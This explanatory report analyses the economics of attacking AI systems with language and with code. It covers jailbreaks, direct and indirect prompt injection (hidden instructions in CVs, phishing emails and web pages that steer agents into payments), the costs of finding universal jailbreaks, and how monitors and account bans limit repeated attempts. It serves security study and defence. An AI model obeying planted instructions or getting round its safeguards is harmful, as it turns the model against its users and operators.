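# The economics of attacking AI systems through language rather than code

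## What is a language attack, and what does an attacker pay for?

A language attack tries to make an AI system act against the interests of its operator or user through the text, speech or images that the system interprets. These systems run on large language models, which are programs that learn from huge quantities of writing how to continue a piece of text. Companies have used these models to build chat assistants, customer-service bots and agents, which are AI systems that use tools to take actions such as sending email, running code or making payments. Attackers have long broken into computers with technical exploits, which use flaws in software, hardware or configuration. They can use either method against an AI product, because ordinary software surrounds the model.

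Security economics treats attackers as people with budgets. An attacker who wants money weighs what an attack costs against what it will probably bring in, and ignores a weakness that costs more to exploit than it returns. Language attacks are cheap to write and require no training in programming, but whether they are a better bargain than code attacks depends on how many targets the attacker can reach and how often the attack works.

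### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and technical exploits

A jailbreak is a language attack in which a user gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, such as giving instructions for making a drug when it would normally refuse. A universal jailbreak is a reusable method that works on most harmful requests in a given domain. If a jailbreak is narrow, meaning it works only on a particular request or a few like it, the attacker has to start again for the next one.

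The difference mattered in June 2026, when the US government ordered the developer Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company switched both off for all customers. The software developer Willison (2026) covered the affair on his weblog. Testers had given Fable 5 code with known and planted flaws. The model refused to review the code for security issues but repaired it on request, and the testers then manually turned the output into scripts that tested the repairs. Anthropic called this "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read the government's report, thought it was not a bypass, because defenders need such a model to find and fix flaws.

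A prompt injection overrides an application's instructions. Many applications add whatever the user types to a prompt the developer wrote in advance. In a September 2022 post, Willison gave the example of a translation service that combines a fixed request to translate with the user's text. If a user types a command instead of text to translate, and the model obeys it, the user has carried out a direct prompt injection.

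The injection is indirect when the attacker plants it in content that the system reads, such as a web page or email. David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gave a hypothetical example in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. A recruiter uses a model to score job applications, and a candidate, without accessing the recruiter's system, hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it.

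SQL injection, the other half of that comparison, is a technical exploit nearly thirty years old. Programs use SQL to query databases. If a website's code inserts a visitor's input directly into a database command, the visitor can type SQL into an ordinary form field and the database will run it, which can expose the whole database.

Specialists disagree about how to distinguish jailbreaks from injections. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classes jailbreaks as "direct prompting" attacks, in which the attacker is the system's main user. Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, had complained that an earlier NIST edition wrongly made jailbreaks a subset of prompt injection. For counting costs, it is more useful to distinguish attacks by who writes the hostile text. A jailbreaker holds an account, sees every reply and can try again immediately. The author of an indirect injection is a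 third party who may not see any reply, and the person harmed is often the user.

### One stream of text

Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries. They fix the command in advance and mark places for the visitor's text, which the database engine then treats as data. A language model has no such places. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's question and any retrieved web page as a single sequence of tokens (words and word fragments), and it predicts the next token from all of them. Nothing enforces a boundary between instructions to obey and text to read. David C therefore thinks that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. The NCSC advises treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component whose privileges a stranger can exploit through language, and limiting those privileges with ordinary software.

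Developers do mark the parts of the stream with role tags, which show whether text comes from the user, a tool or the model's own reasoning. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how much these tags affect a model's internal processing. They wrapped identical passages in each of five role tags and trained simple classifiers to identify the role from the model's internal activity. Only the tags differed, so the classifiers could not rely on the wording of the passages. The researchers then ran the classifiers on a short conversation about gardening. With correct tags, the classifiers assigned the model's reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning. The figure was 83% with no tags and 85% when the entire conversation was tagged as the user's words, which showed that the text's style had overridden its tag.

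That case study used one open model, but the researchers found the same pattern in others. The pattern also held for attacks. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% when the classifiers measured the least confusion about roles to 70% when they measured the most.

Training can still make injection harder. On one open model, the defence in *SecPO* (2026) raised the mean cost of a successful attack from $5.92 to $34.90. But this doesn't repair the flaw, and in June 2026 Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software risks, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). Once a software maker repairs a flaw, the attacker's spending on finding it loses most of its value. An attacker whose phrase is blocked can reword it, however, and David C notes that the possible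 rewordings are infinite.

Even a perfect boundary between instructions and data would not stop every language attack, because some contain no instruction. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) describes tests on a stock-trading agent that ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model. Invented market news changed the agent's decision in 62% of runs, compared with 14% for text that tried to give it orders. A trading agent ought to use news, so the boundary would not protect it from news that is false.

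### The attacker's bill

The attacker first pays for discovery, which means finding a wording that works, or finding a flaw in code and building a tool that uses it. The attacker pays for this once, and it usually makes up most of the fixed cost.

Delivery means getting the text to the system. A jailbreaker needs an account to do this, while an attacker using indirect injection needs a page, message or file that the system will read, which some attackers already have. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails with hidden instructions for AI assistants alongside the usual bait for human readers. The sender was going to send the email anyway, so targeting the assistant too adds almost no cost. Criminals who spread ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, often have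 to buy access to the victim's system. *Winning the Ransomware Lottery* (2021) collects prices for this initial access, which cost most in the United States, at $400.

An attacker also spends messages or model queries on each attempt. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, can hide how many were needed. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out that the standard measure runs an attack once per forbidden request and records only whether it worked, so a success that took fifty queries counts the same as one that took a single query. The paper's own measure takes up to a fifth off the score of a successful attack, depending on the extra queries it needed. Providers can make repeated attempts harder by limiting the number of queries, which is among the measures that NIST lists.

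Getting into an AI system rarely earns an attacker anything by itself. Schneier on Security's *The Promptware Kill Chain*, a February 2026 essay by Bruce Schneier and three co-authors, divides an attack into seven stages, starting with injection. Before committing the intended theft or fraud, the attacker may also have to get past the model's safeguards, find out what the system can reach (reconnaissance), maintain access, send new instructions remotely and spread to other systems. Not every attack needs every stage, and neither of the two demonstrations the essay describes in detail included reconnaissance or remote instructions.

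Handling the proceeds also costs money, and *Economic Analysis of Ransomware* (2017) subtracts that cost from each ransom in its formula for criminal profit. AI agents that can make payments may shorten the process of getting money from an attack. In July, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to steer agents into cryptocurrency payments, an attack in which injecting the text and collecting the money are nearly one step.

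The last item is the risk of punishment, which is roughly the chance of getting caught times what the attacker would then lose. A jailbreaker may lose an account, and NIST suggests bans and identity checks as deterrents. These measures are less of a deterrent to someone who plants text on a web page and has no account to lose. Any attacker could in principle be prosecuted. The risk of punishment is the hardest item to estimate, and the published formulas for ransomware profits mostly omit it.

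### From a toy equation to a break-even gain

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, put an attacker's reckoning into one line:

value = profit per exploit × number affected − cost of finding the flaw and developing the exploit

Carlini and colleagues call this a toy model, and it covers only attackers who want money, not those motivated by curiosity, ideology or espionage. An attacker can increase profit by earning more from each victim (which includes spending less on turning access into money), reaching more victims, or developing the attack more cheaply. The model explains much of the familiar pattern of cybercrime, because a large upfront cost has to be spread over many victims. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users costs less than one for a program with 10 million, but nowhere near a thousand times less, so criminals have mostly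 ignored little-used software. They expect language models to change that by doing the attacker's work more cheaply, which is a different issue from attacks on the models themselves.

The equation has no term for the cost of each attempt. Its source does. In the ransomware model of Laszka, Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *On the Economics of Ransomware*, the attacker pays a fixed development cost and then a further cost for every unit of effort. Putting the second cost back gives a simple test of whether an attack pays. Suppose an attacker spends a fixed cost F, then makes one attempt on each of n targets at a cost of c per attempt. Each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each success brings in a gain g. Then:

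expected profit = n × p × g − n × c − F

Setting the profit to zero and solving for g gives the break-even gain, the least that each success must bring in:

break-even gain = c/p + F/(np)

The term c/p is the cost of all the attempts behind one success. If one attempt in a hundred works, the attacker pays for a hundred attempts per success on average. The term F/(np) is each success's share of the fixed cost, and it shrinks as the number of targets grows.

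Ransomware offers a published example of the first term. *Winning the Ransomware Lottery* assumes that an attack costs $4,200 and that a victim has a 56% chance of paying, which puts the minimum ransom at $7,500. Including the chance that the attack succeeds (about 54%, working back from the result) raises the minimum to roughly $13,889. For language attacks, p likewise has to cover the whole chain from first message to payment, because a model following a planted instruction does not by itself earn the attacker any money.

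The inputs in this example are all invented to illustrate the formula. One attacker uses a language attack that has a fixed cost of $100 and works 1% of the time. The other uses a technical exploit that has a fixed cost of $50,000 and works 20% of the time. Both attacks cost $0.05 per attempt.

| Number of targets | Break-even gain, language attack | Break-even gain, technical exploit |
|---|---|---|
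| 1,000 | $15 | about $250 |
| 10,000 | $6 | about $25 |
| about 50,500 | $5.20 | $5.20 |
| 1,000,000 | about $5 | $0.50 |

At 10,000 targets, the language attacker has spent $600 in total and the exploit attacker $50,500. Many people can find $600, so the low fixed cost favours small attackers, who could never have paid for the exploit. Past about 50,500 targets, a reliable exploit costs less per victim, and at scale it can be much cheaper. The language attacker keeps paying for ninety-nine failures with every success, so the break-even gain never falls below $5, however many targets there are.

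The crossing point is sensitive to the inputs, especially p, the success rate. If the language attack's success rate rises from 1% to 10%, the lines cross near 996,000 targets. If it rises to 20%, the same as the exploit's, the lines never cross and the language attack is cheaper at every scale. Real success rates vary widely with the setting. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025) tested profit-seeking prompt injection against customer-service agents and found a success rate of about 56% for airline support, several times the rate in some other domains.

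The cost per attempt, c, can change the result just as much. A jailbreaker pays for every query, but one public post can affect every agent that reads it, and the trading-agent attack in *Fake News, Real Crashes* required no access to the model or to a broker. If c falls to zero for the language attack alone, its break-even gain at a million targets drops from about $5 to one cent.

The formula also holds p constant however many targets the attacker tries, which makes large campaigns look more profitable than they are. Laszka and colleagues account for diminishing returns, since organisations take precautions as word of an attack spreads and new victims become harder to find. Defenders who notice a campaign may also stop it altogether, and the attacker then has to pay the fixed cost again. With the invented figures, a language attacker who had to develop ten different wordings to get through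 10,000 targets would need $15 from each success, which is still less than the $25 needed for an exploit that nobody ever patched.

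## How much does it cost to break an AI system with words?

The $100 fixed cost in that example was made up, but some jailbreaks now have measured costs. In July 2026, finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 in usage fees for one leading model and about $278 for another. The same search found none for two others. For prompt injection, developers mostly publish success rates, and converting those to costs depends on how many times the attacker can try.

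### Four models under the same attacks

The prices come from FAR.AI, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, that also tests models for developers before release. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) attacked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. They tried to get help that the models should refuse to give in five domains: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear threats, explosives, and cyberattacks.

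The team started from 67 techniques, most adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Some techniques embed the harmful request in another kind of text, while others disguise its wording or add pressure around it. Combining them gives more than 100 million possible jailbreaks, or variants. The researchers drew 1,000 variants at random. An experienced red-teamer, someone who attacks systems to find their flaws, built another 500 by hand from combinations that tend to work.

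A variant counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of a domain's 72 harmful requests. Testing all 1,500 variants on every request against four models would have taken more than two million attempts, so the researchers first tried each variant on only eight requests per domain. Variants that worked on at least half of those were tested on 24 new requests, and those that worked on at least half of the 24 were tested on the full 72.

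Automated graders judged the answers and agreed with human labels on 89% of 600 sample answers. They missed 23.6% of real successes but counted only 2.3% of failures as successes, so the true number of universal jailbreaks is probably higher than the count.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Among 500 expert variants | Average cost of one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
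| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found (lower bound $14,200) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found (lower bound $14,200) |

The average is what the team spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. Multiplying the average by that number gives a total cost for the random search of roughly $3,700 for Grok 4.5 and $5,000 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Almost anyone who wants to attack a model could afford that, and an attacker can stop at the first success.

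Skill makes the search much shorter. About 6% of the random variants were universal against Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert's. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were about 2% and 46%. Someone who knows which techniques tend to work could therefore expect to find a universal jailbreak of either model within the first two or three variants. The expert had not tailored the variants to any model, and they mostly succeeded in the same places as the random ones, but more often.

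Newer models are not always harder to break. Ten of the expert's variants were universal jailbreaks in biology against Grok 4.3, but none of them was against its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. Anthropic's and OpenAI's previous models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, withstood every variant, as did their successors.

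Jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 that passed the bar in at least one domain cost $58 on average, and none passed it in biology. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), overstates this result by saying that $58 was enough for an attack that worked in every domain.

The $14,200 for the other two models is a minimum, based on the same reasoning as a statistical shortcut called the rule of three. If n independent trials all fail, one can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 3/n. After 1,500 failures, for example, the rate is probably below 0.2%. Timm and colleagues are similarly 95% confident that, if a universal jailbreak exists, an attacker using their method would have to spend at least $14,200 to find it.

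That makes $14,200 a lower bound on the cost of finding a jailbreak with one search method. Nobody has bought or found a jailbreak of these models for that sum with the FAR.AI toolkit, so it is not a price. A longer search that also failed would have raised the bound without any change in the models. The same figure applies to Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology, so we can't tell from it whether Fable 5 is better defended than they are in that domain.

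### What one attacker would pay

An attacker may need only one jailbreak, and an average over 63 of them can mislead if many are near-copies. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, for a thrifty attacker who tries variants in random order and stops at the first one that proves reliable:

expected cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates tried × correction for near-duplicates

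Each attempt costs the developer's fee for one query. In the model, the attacker tries each candidate on eight requests and drops it if it fails more than half of them. The attacker tries each remaining candidate on 95 more requests, for a total of 103, which is enough to be reasonably sure that it meets the 75% bar. If one candidate in ten passes the first test, the attacker makes an average of 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per candidate.

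The number of candidates the attacker has to try depends on how common working jailbreaks are. If one in fifty works, it takes fifty tries on average. The last term corrects for repetition. Ten jailbreaks built on the same idea reveal about one weakness, so a raw count makes the model look easier to break than it is. The researchers measured how many techniques the successful variants shared and raised the cost estimate accordingly.

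With invented inputs of $0.05 per attempt, 17.5 attempts per candidate, fifty candidates and a correction of 2, the sum is:

$0.05 × 17.5 × 50 × 2 = $87.50

An attacker who skipped the short test and ran all 103 requests on every candidate would pay $515 on the same inputs. The real estimates for the thrifty attacker were:

| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
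|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | none found | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | none found | $393 | $316 | $581 |

The costs in this table are all higher than the headline averages of $58 and $278, which are for a jailbreak that works in any one of the five domains. Here the attacker wants a jailbreak for a particular domain, also pays for the confirming test, and gets less credit for near-duplicates.

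The choice of measure can change which domain looks weakest. By the simple average, cyber was the cheapest domain in which to break Grok 4.5, at $24, but in the fuller estimate it was the most expensive of the four domains where the model broke. One possible reason is that many of the cyber jailbreaks were versions of the same few ideas.

The dollar figures also depend on how the attacker tests. Grok 4.5's median across the five domains is $164 with the eight-request test, $129 with a one-request test and $925 with no short test. Gemini 3.1 Pro's medians in the same three cases are $393, $323 and $3,300. The ranking is more stable than the prices, since Grok 4.5 was the cheapest to break under every setting the researchers tried, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro.

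### What the price leaves out

These estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit. The $58 figure excludes the time of the eleven technical contributors who built the toolkit, the test requests and the automatic graders. The formula also leaves out the cost of accounts that the developer closes during the attack. An attacker starting from nothing would pay more. FAR.AI says its figures measure how hard an attack is to find, not its market price.

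A successful jailbreak may also be worth less than it appears. The graders checked whether an answer was detailed and relevant, but not whether it was correct. Someone who wants to build a weapon and lacks the training to spot a mistake could pay for a working jailbreak and get a useless procedure. Timm and colleagues doubt that such errors offer much protection, because recent research suggests that more capable models lose less of their ability when jailbroken.

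FAR.AI's test also makes the strongest models look safer than they are, because it used only fixed attacks, which the attacker writes in advance. An adaptive attacker changes the attack in response to the model's replies. That takes many queries against the live model, so the team left adaptive methods for a later edition, although it expects them to do best against the most robust models. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test was deliberately not the hardest possible. *The Attacker Moves Second*, a paper from October 2025, reports that defences tested only on fixed attacks look stronger than they are.

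Prices like these also go out of date quickly. The security company F5 publishes its own monthly ranking of models by score. In August, F5 Labs (2026) ranked Fable 5 first and Grok 4.5 last, in line with FAR.AI's results. A later edition of F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* ranks a newer model, Grok 4.7 High, third. The scores don't convert into the dollar cost of breaking a model, but they suggest that $58 may already be much too low for the latest Grok.

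OpenAI has also replaced its model, with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. According to OpenAI, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol had a perfect record against FAR.AI, probably in part because FAR.AI attacked the finished product, in which separate filters check the conversation, while OpenAI's robustness tests usually attack the model alone. If so, much of Sol's resistance came from those filters.

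### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, measures the labour that FAR.AI's estimate omits. It records how long its red-teamers need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart between 2024 and 2025, both attacked with requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes using a weakness that was already public. The second required a new jailbreak and more than seven hours, about forty times the effort.

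At an assumed wage of $150 an hour, the cost of labour rose from $25 to more than $1,050. The expert's time on the better-defended system would therefore cost far more than the $58 or $278 in query fees it took to break the weaker models in FAR.AI's test. The institute expects a novice to need much longer than its staff did.

Seven hours is close to the top of the range in these tests, because biology is among the domains that developers defend most heavily. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the institute reported that breaking a model's safeguards took five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. He also said that open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, were fifteen times easier to break than closed ones. Anyone with a downloaded copy can remove its refusal training and switch off any filters, and the developer cannot patch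 it.

The institute found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. Some systems were harder to break than others, which it attributes mainly to how much work developers put into their defences, since more capable models were not reliably harder to attack. In data from a public competition, a model's score on a hard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks.

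The Decoder reports that the institute more recently needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including tasks with many steps. FAR.AI had found nothing against the same model with its 1,500 variants.

The gap is just as wide for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), which reports the company's safety tests of the model, describes several rounds of attack and repair with the institute. The institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. The jailbreaks worked throughout long tasks, such as finding software flaws and developing exploits, with no apparent loss in the model's ability. At the assumed $150 an hour, an eight-hour day costs $1,200, less than a tenth of FAR.AI's $14,200 lower bound.

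The two results are compatible, since the lower bound applies only to someone drawing FAR.AI's fixed variants at random, while the institute's staff could adapt. They could also read the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, see the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and watch the filters' decisions as they worked, none of which a criminal could do. In earlier tests of its biology safeguards, OpenAI had also given the institute versions of its models with some guardrails removed and switched off certain defences on request. An outsider would probably need longer, though nobody has published how much longer.

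At least one more result suggests that Sol can be broken in practice. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, August 2026) cites a recent universal jailbreak that got Sol to help with cyberattacks. Sol had passed a test by FAR.AI, which Gleave runs.

Computing power has been a poor substitute for expertise so far. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. Renting that much computing time would have cost an outsider more than $1 million, assuming a price of $1.50 per GPU hour.

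OpenAI tested the best jailbreak from the search on a set of cybersecurity tasks. When the filters could not block anything, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, almost the same as the 83.6% it solved without a jailbreak. With the filters on, it solved 10.0%, and after OpenAI strengthened them, it solved none. The institute's experts got further within hours, but the comparison is unfair because they had an inside view of the filters that the automated search lacked.

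Anthropic reports less information that can be converted into hours of attack effort. Its system card for Fable 5 describes internal and external attacks on the model's cyber safeguards. Anthropic explains there that when the filters detect a cyber request, the older and less capable Opus 4.8 takes over. An attacker who gets an answer may therefore have reached only the weaker model.

People also disagree about what counts as a break. Shortly after Fable 5 launched, an AI hacker claimed to have jailbroken it, and SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that the company rejected the claim. The June dispute over Fable 5 raised a similar issue, since Anthropic described that jailbreak as narrow. A narrow jailbreak can cost almost nothing, so a price means little unless it comes with a description of what the attack had to achieve.

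Even a universal jailbreak may not last. Timm and colleagues adapted published prompts rather than copying them, because developers block the exact wording of widely circulated attacks. OpenAI worked to block the specific jailbreaks that the UK institute reported, though the institute still expects further testing to find similar ones. This makes an attacker's fixed cost closer to a recurring expense. If each jailbreak took seven hours of work and lasted a month, the labour would cost about $12,600 a year at $150 an hour.

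### Agents that read hostile text

The cost of a prompt injection is harder to estimate because the attacker may never see the agent's response, so time spent interacting with the target is a poor guide. Most published evidence comes from competitions, in which many people attack the same agents, and from developers' own tests.

Gray Swan, a company that builds tools for attacking AI systems, and the UK AI Security Institute ran a competition to find vulnerabilities in AI agents. The institute reported in its review of the year that the competition identified 62,000 of them. That figure counts only successes, so estimating the cost of an attack would also require the number of failed attempts and the hours spent on them. The prize money matters too, because it attracts effort much as a bug bounty does.

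OpenAI tests its models against known prompt injections in the results that an agent's tools return. When the tools were web search and other functions the model could call, the attacks succeeded 57.7% of the time against GPT-5.1, 30.3% against GPT-5.4 and 9.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate for the cheaper GPT-5.6 Terra was lower than Sol's, at 5.4%. In a second test, with attacks placed in connected services, the rate fell from 35.1% for GPT-5.1 to zero for Sol.

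Known attacks are an easy test because a developer can train a model against them. OpenAI has retired both tests because recent models score too well on them, and it now relies on an automated attacker called GPT-Red, which it trained to generate new attacks and search for weaknesses specific to its target.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to GPT-Red's indirect injections rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which means the share of queries that succeeded fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. Because OpenAI counts every query the attacker makes, these rates imply that GPT-Red needed about 27 queries per success before Astra and about 476 with it. At a hypothetical $0.05 per query, the cost of one success would have risen from about $1.30 to about $24.

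These scores may overstate Astra's resistance to attack. OpenAI used the GPT-Red approach to train the model as well as to test it, and a model trained against one attacker may do worse against another. In its fixed jailbreak tests, the company addressed this by taking half the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training. Astra still refused at high rates, which is some evidence that its training carries over to unfamiliar attacks, though only for jailbreaks.

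Customer-service agents can be much more vulnerable than these figures suggest. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* found a 56% attack success rate for airline support, about fifteen times the 3.77% that GPT-Red achieved before Astra. The targets and attacks were different, so the comparison is weak evidence about which system is safer. It does show that a success rate from a developer's test can't be assumed to apply to the products businesses build.

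### What repetition does to a low success rate

A success rate of 1% sounds safe. If the attacker can keep trying, it isn't. Suppose each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent. The chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1%, the chance that 100 tries all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The table applies the same formula to the 1% rate and to the measured rates for OpenAI's models.

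| Success rate per try | After 10 tries | After 100 tries | After 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0% (GPT-5.6 Sol, known attacks on search and functions) | 61% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 3.77% (GPT-Red, before Astra) | 32% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 1% (example) | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.21% (GPT-Red, Astra) | 2% | 19% | 88% |

Astra's improvement is still valuable, because an attacker would need about 330 tries for an even chance of success, up from about 18. Whether that is enough depends on how many tries the attacker gets. Each hostile message or page the agent reads is one try. An agent that reads one supplier's invoices may receive a hostile message a few times a year, while one that browses the web for millions of people could run into hostile pages constantly.

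Real attempts are rarely independent, which can help either the attacker or the defender. Suppose a 1% average success rate comes from 100 tasks, where the attack always works on one and never on the other 99. Repeating the attack on one of those 99 would achieve nothing, so the 63% figure would be far too high. But an attacker who learns from each refusal improves, so the formula underestimates their chance of success.

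OpenAI measures how well its models withstand repeated attempts in one of its jailbreak tests. Attackers converse with the model and adjust their approach as they go, and the model passes at n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. OpenAI reports that Astra did better on this test than earlier models. A pass rate for a stated number of attempts is more useful to a buyer than a single average, because it shows how quickly the risk of failure grows with repeated attempts.

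Developers can also limit how many times an attacker can try. OpenAI reviews accounts that keep triggering its monitors and can restrict, suspend or ban them. Suppose each jailbreak attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attacker loses an account after every ten attempts. Each account then gives about a 10% chance of success, so the attacker needs roughly ten accounts on average. The cost to break therefore depends heavily on the price of an account, which is why identity checks can matter more than the fee for a query.

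Attacking an AI system is harder when the task takes many steps. OpenAI worries less about narrow jailbreaks in the cyber domain because serious misuse takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. It argues that if each exchange needed its own jailbreak, the attacker's cost would rise exponentially. If a jailbreak works 90% of the time at each step, an attacker would complete a 50-step task without a failure in only about one run out of 200.

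But that holds only if a single failure ends the run. An attacker who can retry the failed step needs about 56 attempts to finish the 50 steps, and the cost grows in proportion to the length of the task. OpenAI's argument therefore depends on its monitors detecting the failures and cutting the attacker off. A universal jailbreak avoids much of the problem because the attacker doesn't need new wording for every step.

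## How much does it cost to break one with code?

An attacker who can't talk an AI system into misbehaving can still break into the servers, websites and add-ons around it. That used to take rare skills or the money to hire someone who had them. But in October 2026, Reuters reported that a hacker had used AI agents to break into websites belonging to more than 100 companies, for about $50 each. FAR.AI spent an average of $58 on each universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5, so attacking with language is no longer clearly cheaper than attacking with code.

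### What exploits cost when people wrote them

The best-known prices are for exploits of zero-days, software flaws that the maker doesn't yet know about. Brokers buy these exploits and resell them, mostly to governments, and some publish what they will pay. In 2023, the broker Operation Zero offered $20 million for phone exploits, SecurityWeek reported, while its rivals Zerodium and Crowdfense publicly listed top prices of $2.5 million and $3 million. Operation Zero's chief executive thought the rivals were probably paying more than their old lists showed.

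In 2024, Crowdfense raised its offers for a way into an iPhone to between $5 million and $7 million, according to 9to5Mac. They are still among the newest public offers. Trend Micro's *How State Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter*, which surveys price lists as of early 2026, includes the 2024 programme and its $30 million budget. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, gives Crowdfense's current maximum as $7 million for iPhones and $5 million for Android phones. The top prices are for attacks that need no action by the phone's owner and leave no trace. ForkLog also reports that Apple and Google now update their software faster, so exploits stay useful for less time.

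*Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026) grades prices by how well they are documented, and ranks brokers' lists near the bottom because an offer is weaker evidence than a sale. One of its better-supported figures is the $900,000 that the company Azimuth received for getting into the iPhone of a gunman in the San Bernardino shooting. At the low end, a seller on a criminal forum asked $30,000 for an exploit of FortiOS, the software that runs a common brand of firewall. Trend Micro found a similar gap in archived prices from a Chinese buying programme, which paid much less for flaws in devices at the edge of a network than for exploits of the computers behind them.

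Ellis (2026), in *What Is a Bug Worth?*, argues that a flaw is worth whatever someone expects to gain by using it. A $7 million offer therefore reflects how much a government wants to read someone's phone unnoticed, as well as how hard the exploit is to write. Few AI products depend on software as well defended as an iPhone's, so the price of breaking into an AI product was always likely to be nearer the firewall end of the range.

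Most of the cost of an exploit used to be skilled labour. A researcher had to find a flaw, work out whether an outsider's input could reach it, and turn what was often just a crash into control of the machine. The exploit also had to get past the operating system's defences and work reliably, since an attacker may get only one chance. Professional testers told Anthropic that some exploits its model wrote within hours would have taken them weeks. Three 40-hour weeks would cost $18,000 at the $150 an hour assumed earlier for expert red-teamers, not counting the time spent finding the flaw.

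### Flaws in software that nobody checks

As the toy equation showed, little-used software rarely repays the cost of an exploit. Honest researchers also have little reason to study small programs, because the work brings less money and recognition. Carlini and colleagues argued in May 2025 that such programs are full of easy-to-find flaws that have survived only because nobody could afford to look for them. They estimated that if finding a flaw costs even $1,000, an attacker needs several thousand potential victims to expect a profit.

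Researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the source code of 200 Chrome extensions, which are small add-on programs for the browser, and report any flaws it found. Each extension had fewer than 1,000 users. The scan cost $270, or $1.35 per extension. The model flagged 54 extensions, and the researchers confirmed by hand that 19 were vulnerable, three of them severely. The model's fees came to $90 per severely vulnerable extension.

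Checking the reports could easily have cost more than producing them. At half an hour per report and $150 an hour, checking all 54 would have added $4,050 in labour and raised the cost per severe flaw to $1,440. The model also couldn't produce demonstration exploits, partly because many required steps it refused to take, such as creating social media accounts. To recover the cost of one severe flaw, an attacker with 1,000 potential victims would need to make 9 cents from each if only the fees are counted, or $1.44 if labour is included.

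One extension fetched its settings from a web address that the developer had let expire, so anyone who registered it could have sent hostile code to every user. The researchers reported the flaws to the developers. One developer fixed the extension, and the others did not reply. A cheap exploit for neglected software may therefore keep working longer than an expensive one for an iPhone.

In another case study, the researchers searched half a million emails from the failed energy company Enron for passwords, as an attacker might after a break-in. A conventional tool did this for $1.50 and found just over 300. The cheapest suitable language models cost $60 to $100 and found more than 600, which would be worth the extra money if a password sold for more than about 40 cents. A more capable model worked out from one employee's emails that he was having an affair, which a blackmailer could use.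 Running it on the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars, too much to be worthwhile for most victims at 2025 prices. But prices were falling quickly. GPT-4o-mini was already more than 100 times cheaper than the original GPT-4, and better at finding passwords.

### What AI-written exploits cost in 2026

Carlini and colleagues assumed in 2025 that models were not yet good at finding new flaws in popular software. Within a year, models had become good at this and could also write the exploits.

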